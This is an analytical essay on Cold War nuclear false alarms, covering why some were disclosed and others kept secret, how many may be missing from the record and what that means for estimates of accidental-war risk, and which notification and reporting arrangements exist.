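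Even then, newspaper readers did not learn much about the lesser alarms. Citing the Senate report, the Christian Science Monitor's *Those ICBM false alarms?* said there had been 147 false alarms in 18 months, four of which had led to preliminary action to protect the forces. Both numbers are misleading. The 147 were Hart and Goldwater's count of the Missile Display Conferences that officers had called to evaluate possible threats, 78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980, and some of these were presumably about real launches. The four were the Threat Assessment Conferences. They included one in October 1979, when no forces are known to have moved, but not the bomber alert of 6 June 1980.

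All three Soviet alarms in the table became public after the Soviet Union ended. Its end was probably necessary, since General Votintsev retired in 1986 but thanked *Pravda* in 1992 for his first chance to discuss his troops in the open press. But it was not enough, because the other two alarms did not become public for about another eleven years, when someone described them in a book.

Political advantage better explains what people said about a false alarm than whether the alarm became public. Yeltsin had good political reasons to talk about his nuclear briefcase in 1995, but Interfax had reported the rocket the day before he did so.

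Fear of punishment may have kept some officers quiet, though there is little evidence for this. Petrov thought that rewarding him would have meant blaming somebody else, and the general who finally named him had already retired, so he was no longer risking his career. But secrecy rules alone could explain why serving officers said nothing, and nobody is known to have been punished for making any of these ten alarms public.

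All ten alarms eventually became public, so they cannot show what keeps an alarm secret permanently. Aircraft may have taken off during other alarms that the public has never heard of.

### October and November 1979

The alarms of 3 October and 9 November 1979 make the closest comparison between a publicised alarm and an obscure one. They happened in the same country less than six weeks apart, and both escalated to a Threat Assessment Conference. The Pentagon announced the November alarm the same evening, but the October alarm first became public a year later, in one sentence of the Senate report.

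Several differences could explain this. In October, at four in the morning Washington time, one radar reported a single missile heading for open sea. The November alarm came in the middle of a working morning and indicated a mass raid. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that it appeared at all four main command posts. Aircraft then took off in two countries.

The two alarms also had different causes. If the October alarm had become public, the Soviet Union would have learned that an American radar could show a missile that was not there. The November alarm came from test data in a computer, which was embarrassing but revealed nothing about the sensors.

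How far officers believed the warnings does not explain why the November alarm became public and the October one stayed out of the news. Officers found the October alarm more believable. NORAD repeatedly expressed high confidence in its system during that alarm, whereas its officers thought the November warning very probably false almost from the start.

Two cases are not enough to show which of the other differences mattered, because all of them made publicity more likely in November. To separate their effects, a historian would need an alarm that combined them differently, such as one in which the apparent attack was huge but no forces were moved.

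On 28 May 1980, screens showed thousands of missiles for about six seconds. Nobody took alert action, and the alarm stayed secret for almost 32 years. When the same component failed for much longer on 3 June, bomber crews started their engines, and the story was public in three days. The size of the apparent attack, the cause and the political climate cannot explain the difference. That leaves how long the alarm lasted and whether forces reacted, which are hard to separate because six seconds was too short for anyone to react.

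### Are there good reasons for secrecy?

A government may reasonably want to hide how its sensors fail. If the Soviet Union had known that the Mount Hebo radar reported missiles that did not exist, it might have hoped that American officers would dismiss a report of a real one. This reason for secrecy weakens as equipment is replaced. Two days after the alarm, Odom told Brzezinski that the radar was an old type that newer ones would replace, yet his memo stayed secret until 2013.

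The Senate's public report also makes it hard to believe that the October alarm, a mistake by one radar, was too sensitive to mention. Hart and Goldwater kept some information for a classified version, but their public report still explained which sensors would detect an attack first and which command posts would receive the data. An appendix named an "unreliable" display system and a 20-year-old routing device, and gave the dates by which NORAD hoped to bypass them.

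Officials also worried about deterrence. In his Department of Defense memo of 7 June 1980, Brown told Carter that command and control was an essential part of the nuclear deterrent, and that the country must avoid incidents that damaged its own confidence or "the Soviets perceptions". This was his reason for keeping publicity to a minimum. If the Soviet Union thought the American warning system was broken, it might be more tempted to attack, and it might also fear that the United States would launch by mistake.

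Publicity did cause diplomatic trouble. TASS used both the November and June alarms against the United States, and the November alarm worried American allies just before they had to decide on new missiles. But there is no sign that either alarm made a Soviet attack more likely. Partial publicity may have done more harm than a full account would have. Brezhnev might have had less to complain about if the Pentagon had explained that the November warning went no higher because officers had quickly judged it false.

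Secrecy can also hide reassuring facts. Podvig writes that the Soviet Union never tried to explain to the United States that it planned to confirm an attack before retaliating. He doubts that Americans would have believed an explanation, since they were sceptical of the Soviet Union's 1982 promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

Another question is how much officers should trust a warning system. Podvig thinks that unreliable Soviet equipment reduced the danger, because operators expected faults and were ready to call an alarm false. Brown feared that American officers who expected faults might dismiss a real attack. Both points concern the officers who read the screens, who need an honest record of failures whether or not the public has one.

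### Thirty-eight pages

Even an alarm that made headlines can take years to document. The Black Vault, a website that publishes government records obtained through freedom-of-information requests, asked several American agencies for documents on the alarm of 3 June 1980. Most replied that they had none. Then a Pentagon office suggested that the National Archives might have some, so it started again there. The first 24 pages arrived nearly two years later, and another 14 came a year after that.

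The agencies may have answered truthfully, since departments transfer old files to archives. But anyone who gave up after the first replies would have concluded that no records survived. The requester also knew the date of the alarm. It is much harder to request papers about an alarm nobody outside the government has heard of.

Scheduled declassification review dates are a poor guide to when documents become public. Odom's memo on the October 1979 alarm was marked for review on 3 October 1999, but it was not released until 15 November 2013, and the National Security Archive did not publish it until March 2022. Brown's memo of 7 June 1980 was due for review in June 2000. In 2012 the National Security Archive still had only a copy it called "massively and overzealously excised", and was appealing for the release of more of the text. A fuller version came out in 2020, forty years after newspapers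 reported the alarm.

Such delays give mistakes time to become part of the standard account. In March 2020, Kimball revised his essay on Cold War false alarms to take account of the Archive's newly declassified documents. This may be when he changed the date of Brzezinski's three o'clock call from November 1979 to June 1980.

### Does secrecy stop organisations learning?

Sagan argues in *The limits of safety* that incomprehension, political manoeuvring and even cover-ups have limited what people have learned from dangerous nuclear incidents. A short conference abstract, *Limits of safety*, sets out the wider theory. Nuclear organisations are so complex that adding safety devices can create hidden ways for several devices to fail together. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure quickly causes others. Their members have narrow interests to protect, which makes it harder to learn from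 accidents.

Blaming a single part or person can end an investigation too early. If officials decide that a bad chip caused an alarm, they can replace the chip and leave the design alone. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan thought officials had blamed the 46-cent chip, or somebody loading the wrong tape, because they did not want to admit more serious faults in the command system. He did not think they were incompetent. Milan's blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Sagan's verdict that the military had done its job "with less success than we knew", but with more than anyone should have expected.

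An organisation can investigate itself and fix its faults without telling the public. The Soviet Union did so after Petrov's alarm, years before *Pravda* mentioned it. The US Air Force also looked well beyond the chip after the June alarms, checking more than 400 circuits and correcting wiring errors.

Knowing about a problem privately was not always enough to get it fixed, though. NORAD's staff had understood the risk of testing software on a live warning computer, but they got a separate test centre only after the alarms, so the decision must have come from people higher up. Publicity may have prompted it, but the alarms alone could have done so.

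The strongest evidence for Sagan comes from Congress's auditors at GAO. Their 1981 report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, blamed poor management and an attempt to make inadequate computers do the job. The auditors also wanted NORAD released from any requirement to use equipment and software from the military's worldwide command network. NORAD's officers had avoided that subject when Hart visited. A review board inside NORAD could hardly have settled the matter, because the decision was not NORAD's to make. Even after the findings were published, a congressional committee complained that the problems remained and blamed foot-dragging by the Joint Chiefs and the Air Force.

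The auditors could have given Congress the same findings in a secret report. Their main advantage was that they did not work for NORAD, and they would have had that advantage whether or not the report was public. Secrecy between the United States and the Soviet Union was harder to overcome. The Soviet training accident of January 1978 would have been a useful warning to NORAD before its own training accident in November 1979, but NORAD had no way of hearing about it, however honestly it investigated its own mistakes.

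## How many false alarms are missing, and does the number change the risk?

Nobody can say with much confidence how many false alarms are missing from the public record, but there are probably many minor ones and perhaps a few serious ones. The minor ones would hardly change estimates of the risk of accidental war, because each would only add another case in which nobody launched anything, but a single missing alarm that a leader believed for ten minutes could change them a great deal.

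### What NORAD counted

According to Hart and Goldwater, American command posts held 3,703 routine Missile Display Conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, or nearly seven a day. The posts also held 147 on possible threats and four Threat Assessment Conferences.

*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh 1985), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, gives a longer series of yearly counts, taken from a letter that the Air Force's Space Command sent in February 1984. Its figures for 1979 match the senators' exactly.

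| Year | Routine Missile Display Conferences | Missile Display Conferences on possible threats | Threat Assessment Conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

None of these columns is a count of false alarms. The routine conferences followed harmless physical events or changes in how the sensors were set up. Many of the conferences on possible threats must have been about real missiles. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985), the Pentagon started a Missile Display Conference whenever NORAD's sensors detected a launch, and NORAD then told the other participants whether the launch threatened North America. Marsh adds that NORAD used the same procedure for Soviet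 test launches, even when intelligence had warned of them, because they were good practice.

The totals do include some false alarms. In March 1980, NORAD convened a Missile Display Conference after test data had been sent out as if it were real, according to the Department of Defense's *NORAD Events* (1980). Nobody outside NORAD can tell how many of the 999 conferences were false alarms like that one.

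The number of conferences on possible threats rose almost sixfold in six years. Marsh gives three harmless reasons for the rise: new sensors were more sensitive and needed testing, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for calling a conference. She does not say how much each contributed, so readers cannot tell from the figures whether the warning system was becoming more or less reliable.

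The six Threat Assessment Conferences are closer to what most people would call serious false alarms. Marsh treats all six as false alarms and writes that the sensor site had no sign of a launch in any of them. This is wrong for at least two. In October 1979 the Mount Hebo radar reported a missile, and in March 1980 the missiles were real.

The total of six may also be too low. In his note of June 1978, Odom had already counted three for that year, but the Space Command letter gives only two for all of 1978. Odom may have miscounted, but he was writing on the day, almost six years before the letter.

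There are also reasons to doubt the zeros from 1981 onwards. Marsh says that no false alarms had occurred since 1980 and credits the extra care taken after the June alarms. But according to an official talking paper on those alarms, the Joint Chiefs also redefined the conferences afterwards. Marsh writes that NORAD's commander would now probably not call a Threat Assessment Conference unless the sensor site confirmed the launch. A fault like the one on 3 June 1980, which showed missiles that no sensor had detected, might therefore have appeared in the 1983 figures as another Missile Display Conference. In 1985 GAO reported that NORAD had worked on the problems behind its false events, but that "the false events have not stopped".

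It is unclear when NORAD stopped releasing these counts, or whether it ever released them regularly. The Senate published one set because it was investigating, and the other reached the public through a student's thesis. Congress had recommended quarterly reports on modernising the warning system, but GAO found no evidence that anyone was submitting them. The public series seems to end with 1983. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) still used the same seven years of data. Its *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) describes the public data on such conferences as limited, for the United States as well as the Soviet Union and Russia.

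### Doubtful entries

Lists of false alarms also contain events that should not be there, and an estimate of what is missing has to leave those out.

Some errors are small copying mistakes. The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War* covers the same 18 months as the Senate report but lists 148 conferences on possible threats instead of 147, and five Threat Assessment Conferences instead of four. The fifth may be the bomber alert of 6 June 1980, which did not reach the level of a Threat Assessment Conference. The larger number is therefore probably not evidence of a hidden alarm.

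The supposed Pacific alert of 1984 is a worse problem because it may appear on lists in two forms. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms* lists a false alert to Soviet forces at sea, dated only 1984. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* lists an alert on 11 August 1984, the day President Reagan joked into a microphone that the bombing of Russia would begin in five minutes. These could be two versions of the same rumour. Reagan's joke was not a report from a warning system, and neither entry belongs in a count.

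A story from Okinawa should also move from this list to a separate one, marked as disputed. In 2015 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published the recollections of John Bordne, a former US Air Force missile technician. He said that crews on the island received an order to launch nuclear cruise missiles during the Cuban missile crisis, and that a captain refused to carry it out. Other veterans of the missile units have disputed this. If Bordne is right, the incident was extremely dangerous, but it was a mistaken launch order, not a mistaken report of an attack.

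The Norwegian rocket of 1995 should stay in the count, because a radar detected it and an alarm apparently followed. But Barrett and colleagues rank it as roughly equivalent to a Missile Attack Conference at which leaders decided not to retaliate. That ranking relies on a part of Yeltsin's story about his briefcase that is probably untrue.

### Matching two lists

Historians can estimate the total number of false alarms by checking how many appear on both of two lists. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

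Suppose one list has *a* alarms, another has *b*, and *m* alarms appear on both. If the lists are independent, the first list should include about the same share of all alarms as it does of the second list's alarms, which is *m*/*b*. Since the first list has *a* alarms, the total is about *a* divided by *m*/*b*, or *ab*/*m*. In an invented example, lists of 5 and 8 alarms that share 4 give an estimated total of 5 × 8 / 4 = 10. Together the lists contain nine different alarms, so an estimated one alarm is missing from both.

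The method works only if someone can tell which entries describe the same event. American Threat Assessment Conferences from January 1979 to June 1980 meet this condition because their dates are known. Hart and Goldwater list four, and Odom's papers refer to the same four. The estimated total is therefore 4 × 4 / 4 = 4, with none missing.

The match is mildly encouraging because the senators got their information from the military, while Odom got his from listening in on the calls. But with so few alarms, a complete match could be luck. If Odom had known of only half of all such conferences, there would still have been a one in sixteen chance that he knew of all four on the senators' list. The estimate applies only to alarms that led to a Threat Assessment Conference, so it does not cover the false display of 28 May 1980.

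The same formula gives a number that is clearly too low when applied to the lists most people read. PBS has a list by the physicist Geoffrey Forden of four serious false alarms: November 1979, June 1980, September 1983 and January 1995. *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball 2019) describes the same four. From these two lists, the formula would estimate only four serious false alarms in the whole period, but Odom's papers alone add others.

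The estimate comes out too low because writers on the subject read each other and the same few sources. An alarm on one list is therefore much more likely to be on the other, and obscure alarms are missing from both. This makes the overlap *m* larger, and the estimated total is smaller because it is divided by *m*. Shared mistakes can sometimes reveal the copying. Kimball blames the June 1980 alarm on software that simulated an attack, but that software caused the November 1979 alarm. If another list had the same mix-up, the two would probably not be independent.

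For this reason, it would be unwise to use the formula on the Soviet alarms. The GlobalSecurity list and Podvig's paper both include the alarms of January 1978, March 1979 and September 1983, but they may have taken the first two from the same Russian book. A General Staff logbook and a set of radar crews' diaries would be a much better pair of sources, if researchers could obtain them.

Lists can also overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high. A complete list of Threat Assessment Conferences and a complete list of bomber alerts would share few entries, because the two often did not coincide. The formula would then give a large number of missing alarms, even though both lists were complete. Long popular lists are hard to use for a similar reason. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War* includes several kinds of event besides false alarms,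 so it is not comparable with a list of NORAD's conferences. Its statement that many incidents probably remain unknown is a reasonable opinion, but not an estimate from the list.

### What disclosure delays imply for recent alarms

How long past alarms took to become public gives a rough idea of how many recent ones are still secret. Of the ten alarms compared earlier, five became public within about a year, one after nine years, and the other four after 24 years or more.

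If recent alarms became public at the same pace, about four in ten of those from 2006 would still be unknown in 2026, so three known alarms from that year would suggest a total of about five. Half or more of the alarms from the past year or so would still be secret. If an American alarm in 2010 took as long to become public as the one in June 1978, it would come out in 2045.

These figures are probably too optimistic, because we know the delay only for alarms that have already become public. Most of the ten happened between 1978 and 1983, so none of those could yet have a delay of fifty years. An alarm from 1979 that becomes public in 2040 would be missing from the comparison, making the usual delay look shorter than it is.

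An alarm that sent aircraft into the air would be at least as hard to hide today as it was during the Cold War. The missing alarms are more likely to have stayed inside command posts. One of them could still have been very serious, since a president can spend several minutes on a secure telephone without anyone outside noticing.

### The undercount of weapon accidents

Accidents with nuclear weapons give some idea of how far an official list can fall short of an internal one. In 1981 the Pentagon published a list of 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. According to Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control* (2013), an earlier study by Sandia, one of the laboratories that develop those weapons, found that at least 1,200 weapons had been involved in significant accidents and incidents between 1950 and March 1968.

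The second number is almost forty times the first, but much of the difference comes from what each organisation was counting. Sandia counted weapons, so an incident involving four bombs counts four times. Its figure also includes lesser incidents that the Pentagon's definition of an accident leaves out, even though it covers fewer years. The gap therefore doesn't show that the Pentagon hid 39 out of every 40 accidents.

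NORAD's figures show a similar gap that did not result from secrecy. Between 1977 and 1983 there were 999 conferences on possible threats but only six Threat Assessment Conferences, a ratio of more than 160 to one. An estimate of how many false alarms are missing therefore means little unless it compares events of the same severity.

The accident figures do support the more limited conclusion that there could be a longer list of false alarms than the public has seen. People who needed to know how weapons behaved in fires and falls kept a far longer list of accidents than the public saw, and outsiders took decades to learn that it existed. Engineers who maintain a radar similarly need to know every time it reports something that isn't there, whether or not anyone called a conference.

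### Why harmless alarms leave the risk bound unchanged

No false alarm in the public record ended in a nuclear launch, which limits how dangerous the average alarm can have been.

Suppose that every alarm independently has the same chance *p* of leading to a launch. The chance of getting through *N* alarms without a launch is then (1 − *p*) to the power *N*. The usual 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent. For more than a few alarms, the bound is about 3/*N*.

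The table compares two possible histories of the same fifty years, one with 20 alarms and one with 200 similar alarms.

| | 20 alarms | 200 alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the chance of launch per alarm | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Alarms per year | 0.4 | 4 |
| Upper bound on launches per year | 0.06 | 0.06 |

If historians discovered 180 more alarms, each alarm would look ten times safer, but there would have been ten times as many, so the yearly bound on the risk would not change. That bound is the risk per alarm, at most 3/*N*, multiplied by the number of alarms per year, *N*/50, which equals 3/50 for any *N*. Someone who knew only that fifty years had passed without a mistaken launch would get the same answer.

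The bound of 0.06 a year is the highest rate of mistaken launch that fits the record reasonably well. At that rate, a mistaken launch at some point in the fifty years would have been about 95 per cent likely. The true rate could be a thousand times lower, and the count of harmless alarms cannot show whether it is.

Barrett and colleagues found a weaker version of the same effect in a much more detailed model. They divided the path to a mistaken war into steps and gave each a probability. An alarm had to occur, officers had to escalate it to a Missile Attack Conference, and leaders had to decide to launch. For a step that had never happened in *n* opportunities, they first assumed that every probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely, then adjusted for those *n* cases. This gives an average estimate of 1/(*n* + 2).

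For the two invented histories, that formula gives an average of 0.018 launches a year with 20 alarms and 0.020 with 200. Ten times as many alarms raises the estimate by only about a tenth, and that difference arises because the starting assumption has more influence when there are few alarms. When Barrett and colleagues lowered the alarm rates in their own model, the estimated risk also fell by less than the rates did.

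Using alarm rates from NORAD's figures, their model gave a median risk of about 0.9 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. They warn that some of their starting assumptions probably make individual steps look too likely, and that the model leaves out many ways things could go wrong. They advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to the exact numbers.

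### When missing alarms do change the risk

The cancellation depends on the missing alarms being like the known ones. If they were more dangerous, the upper bound would still be 0.06 a year, since there would still have been no launch, but it would be much harder to believe that the true rate was far below that. Suppose a newly opened archive showed that a Soviet leader had accepted a false warning and was about to give an order when a second call cancelled the warning. This would count as one more harmless alarm in the calculation, but it would be reasonable to conclude that the Cold War had been more dangerous than it had seemed.

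With so little evidence, counting or excluding one doubtful incident can change an important number by half, as the model by Barrett and colleagues shows. For the chance that leaders would launch after a top-level false alarm in calm times, they had just one precedent, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. By their formula, one alarm without a launch gives an average chance of one in three. If the alarm never reached Yeltsin, there are no precedents and the average rises to one in two. Excluding the incident therefore makes leaders look more likely to launch, because there is one less example of a leader who didn't. It should also make top-level alarms look rarer, which lowers the estimate of overall risk.

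Alarms during a crisis are an even bigger exception. Barrett and colleagues cite Bruce Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and that any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. In calm times, a false satellite report would reach that threshold only if radar also indicated an attack, but during a crisis intelligence would already indicate war, so the satellite report alone could be enough. NORAD was also prepared to treat a sensor failure during a crisis as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have disabled the sensor.

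For this reason, hundreds of alarms on quiet days are weak evidence of what one alarm would do in a week like the worst of October 1962. Suppose that only three alarms had ever happened during serious crises. The 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of launch per alarm would then be 63 per cent, which rules out almost nothing. Adding 200 peacetime alarms to those three would lower the bound for the average alarm to about 1.5 per cent, but the bound for alarms during crises would still be 63 per cent.

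Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) argued in *Accidental Nuclear War* that in a serious crisis both superpowers might feel forced to launch on warning, before any missiles landed. Using NORAD's data, they calculated that a lengthy crisis would then have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. Wallace dismissed the idea that an accident could set off a coordinated attack in normal times, telling Peace Magazine that there were "just too many locks on the system".

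In a calculation like theirs, the number of minor alarms greatly affects the estimated risk. Suppose that conferences last three and a half minutes on average, the middle value that Barrett and colleagues used, and that disaster follows if one lasts longer than 12 minutes. The 12-minute limit is invented. If the lengths vary as those models assume, about 3 per cent of conferences would exceed it. At the 1983 rate, a month-long crisis would include 21 conferences on possible threats, and the chance that at least one exceeded the limit would be about 50 per cent. At the 1977 rate, it would include three or four, and the chance would be about 11 per cent.

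Marsh had already objected when an earlier paper by Crissey and Sennott used the figures this way. Crissey and Sennott had counted every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, although many were about real test launches that officers understood. They had also assumed that a conference that lasted too long would lead automatically to retaliation, but a person had to decide at every stage. Both objections are sound, and they make 50 per cent look far too high. Some false alarms would probably still last too long in a crisis, but the counts don't show how many, because they don't include how long each one lasted or what caused it.

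Two false alarms that are harmless separately can also be dangerous if they happen together. Marsh assumed that in peacetime the United States would launch only if satellites and radars both reported an attack. Using a rate of one false alarm a year from all the sensors combined, she calculated the chance that another would begin within 27 minutes, soon enough for the two to overlap. The chance was about 1 in 19,500, so by her method this would happen about once every 19,500 years on average.

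If ten times as many alarms had occurred as Marsh believed, there would be ten times as many chances for a coincidence to start, and each alarm would be ten times as likely to have another close behind it. The average wait for a coincidence would therefore be a hundred times shorter, or about 195 years. The real wait would be longer in both cases, because the two alarms would also have to show roughly the same attack. Still, the risk of a coincidence grows faster than the number of alarms, and the alarms involved could all be minor. The Union of Concerned Scientists makes a similar point about the November 1979 alarm, which would have been much more serious if communications had failed or radars had happened to detect unrelated launches.

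Marsh's calculation also assumes that alarms come at a steady average rate, which there is reason to doubt. All six Threat Assessment Conferences in NORAD's figures fell within three consecutive years. If they had been scattered at random over the seven years covered, the chance of such a cluster would have been about 3 per cent. Officials redefined the conferences after 1980, which may explain part of the cluster. New equipment may explain another part, since false alarms are more common early in a warning system's life, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), which was worried about China's plans to build such a system. If so, an average over several decades would understate the risk in a new system's first years, when officers also have the least experience of dismissing its false alarms.

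Even the absence of any launch is weaker evidence of low risk than it looks. If a false alarm had led to all-out nuclear war, few historians, and perhaps none, would probably be left to count alarms. Anyone who can study the question therefore lives in a world where no such war happened, whether the risk was high or low. How much to allow for this is disputed, but it cannot make the record more reassuring. The problem is smaller for limited mistakes, because if a single missile had been launched in error and the war had stopped there, plenty of people would have survived to write about it. The absence of any such case is therefore better evidence that small mistaken launches are rare than that all-out accidental wars are rare.

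## What reporting of false alarms and near misses already exists?

A 1971 agreement requires the United States and Russia to tell each other immediately about some unexplained missile warnings, but neither is publicly known to have done so for a false alarm. Within the United States, NORAD review boards and Congress have investigated some alarms. The public has no regular source of information about them, only press statements, leaks and declassified papers. Civil aviation has had a better system since 1976, in which people report their own mistakes to an agency that cannot punish them, and parts of it could work for missile warning.

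### What Washington and Moscow must tell each other

The 1971 agreement came out of the first talks on limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. According to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), the American side proposed notices about interference with warning systems. The Soviet side was more interested in matters such as restricting submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft.

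Article 3 of the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971) requires the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately if their missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications. This applies only if the event "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war". Other articles require notice of an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and of planned missile launches that will cross the launching country's border towards the other country.

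Few of the known false alarms clearly fall under Article 3. Petrov's alarm in 1983 might have fallen under it while nobody could say what the satellite had detected. The June 1980 alarm, caused by a faulty chip, probably did not, because no sensor had detected an object and nothing external was interfering with the equipment. Solar noise like that reported at the Riga radar counts as interference, but it hardly created a risk of war.

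The country with the alarm also decides whether there is a risk. Once its officers know that a warning is false, there is no unidentified object left to report. The agreement helps a country that is puzzled by a warning, but does not require it to admit a mistake afterwards. This may be why Brezhnev had to rely on press reports when he complained about the November 1979 alarm.

### Six coded messages

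The protocol of September 1976, which seems to have stayed secret until 2013, was meant to speed up urgent notices. Its text is attached to the Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis*, a paper written for the White House around that time. The sender would transmit the word ATOM and a number over the hotline, the direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow, instead of composing a message. Each side already held the full text that went with each number.

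| Message | Situation | Must the receiver urgently send what it knows? |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that may involve a nuclear detonation | Only as it thinks necessary |
| ATOM 222 | A missile-warning system has detected unidentified objects | Yes |
| ATOM 333 | Something is interfering with a warning system or its communications | Yes |
| ATOM 444 | A failed launch has sent a missile without a nuclear weapon in a direction that could be misunderstood | Only as it thinks necessary |
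| ATOM 555 | An unexplained nuclear incident, about which the sender wants clarification | Yes |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident, about which the sender wants to explain its own actions | Only as it thinks necessary |

ATOM 222 is the message that best fits a false alarm. The sender uses it to request "urgent clarification" and promise more information as soon as possible. In principle, a Soviet duty officer who saw missiles rising from Montana could have had this request sent to Washington.

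On the American side, though, a hotline message would have been hard to send in time. The main terminal was in the Pentagon's command centre, where duty officers also ran the warning conferences. But the Department of Defense paper says that the officer in charge had to confirm with the White House that the president had approved a message before releasing it. The president did not take part in a Threat Assessment Conference, so somebody would have had to find or wake him first.

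A short message could then reach Moscow within about five minutes. Judging by earlier messages between the governments, a reply in Russian took about ten minutes to translate. A question and its answer would therefore have taken at least 15 minutes, but officers dismissed the November 1979 warning in less than six. The exchange could have helped during a longer alarm, such as the one on 3 June 1980, when bomber crews stayed on alert for about half an hour.

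Somebody may have sent one of these messages. According to the same paper, earlier presidents had kept their use of the hotline secret, except for the messages exchanged during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war. The lack of known examples is therefore weak evidence that none were sent.

### Notices of launches

The 1988 launch-notification agreement is meant to prevent false alarms caused by real missiles. Each side must give the other at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, the launch area and the area where it will come down. Each notice covers four days. With such a notice, the American officers who puzzled over the Soviet submarine missiles of March 1980 would have known the target area a day in advance.

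The Norwegian rocket launch of 1995 strengthened the case for sharing more information. In September 1998 presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share data from their warning systems, and in June 2000 the two governments signed a memorandum for a joint centre in Moscow. According to Alberque and colleagues, 16 Americans and 19 Russians were to staff it around the clock, with another 62 Russians in support. They would have exchanged the time, place and direction of launches that their countries' sensors detected, starting with American and Russian missiles and later adding those of other countries.

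The centre never opened. Talks stalled in 2001, when the new Bush administration gave priority to missile defence, and the two sides also disagreed about funding, taxes and who would be liable for accidents. A December 2000 agreement on a more detailed system of notices before and after each launch also failed, because Russia refused to implement it while the United States went ahead with missile defences in Europe. Later talks under President Obama made little progress, and the two governments gave up after Russia broke the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

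This was a loss for handling false alarms. If an American screen had shown 200 Russian missiles, an American officer could have checked with a Russian colleague who was looking at Russian data. It is unclear whether either would have believed the other in a crisis. The published terms concerned launches and objects such as falling spacecraft, so they would not have required anyone to report a warning computer failure.

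The 1988 agreement is still in force. The State Department confirmed in April 2025 that the agreement does not depend on New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear forces, which expired on 5 February 2026. Russia says it kept sending launch notices after it stopped implementing New START in 2023, and it warned Washington before firing its Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in 2024. Neither side has accused the other of stopping, so Alberque and colleagues infer that both still comply in 2026. The inference is reasonable, since governments on such bad terms would have little reason to keep quiet about a breach, but most information about compliance is confidential.

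The 1971 agreement has no end date, and the same study describes its duties in the present tense. The 1976 protocol lasts as long as the agreement does, so both are presumably also in force.

Other nuclear states have some similar arrangements. France and Britain signed accident agreements with the Soviet Union in 1976 and 1977, and India and Pakistan signed one in 2007. More than 140 countries have joined the Hague Code of Conduct, under which members are expected to give advance notice of missile and space launches, but China, Pakistan and North Korea have not. China did notify the United States and some other countries before testing a long-range missile over the Pacific in 2024.

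Countries do not always use the channels they have. In March 2022 India accidentally launched a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan before crashing. The two countries had several hotlines, but India did not use them to warn Pakistan and did not acknowledge the launch until 48 hours later, at a press conference.

### Review boards and Congress

NORAD had a standing rule for investigating its own failures. Hartinger wrote in a March 1980 letter that the board investigating the November 1979 alarm was set up under Regulation 55-97, which provided for reviews of events involving the warning systems. NORAD staff briefed the Air Force chief of staff and other defence officials on the board's work in January 1980, before the last test was complete.

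The board could investigate and recommend changes. Hartinger could order changes inside his own command, but the separate test centre needed money and approval from others. Judging by what NORAD told the Senate, the regulation did not lead to a file on every fault.

Congress has much stronger powers. It can summon officials, withhold money and require a study by law. In September 1982 it passed a law ordering the Pentagon to propose new ways of reducing the risk of nuclear war, including military and civilian hotlines. The next year a congressional working group called for crisis centres in Washington and Moscow. In 1987 the two governments agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, which now carry the launch notices.

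But Congress can use these powers only on problems it knows about. The senators in 1980 were allowed to see classified material, but NORAD did not routinely tell them about alarms that had not made the news.

### How aviation gets people to report

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026), the newsletter of the reporting system that was set up because of the crash.

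The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted pilots to report such near misses but realised that few would admit them to the agency that could suspend their licences. It therefore asked NASA to collect the reports, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976.

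Anyone may report an aviation incident, or just a hazard, to NASA on paper or online. NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026. A little over half came from airline and air-taxi pilots, and most of the rest came from private pilots and flight attendants. Controllers, mechanics and dispatchers sent fewer than 300 each.

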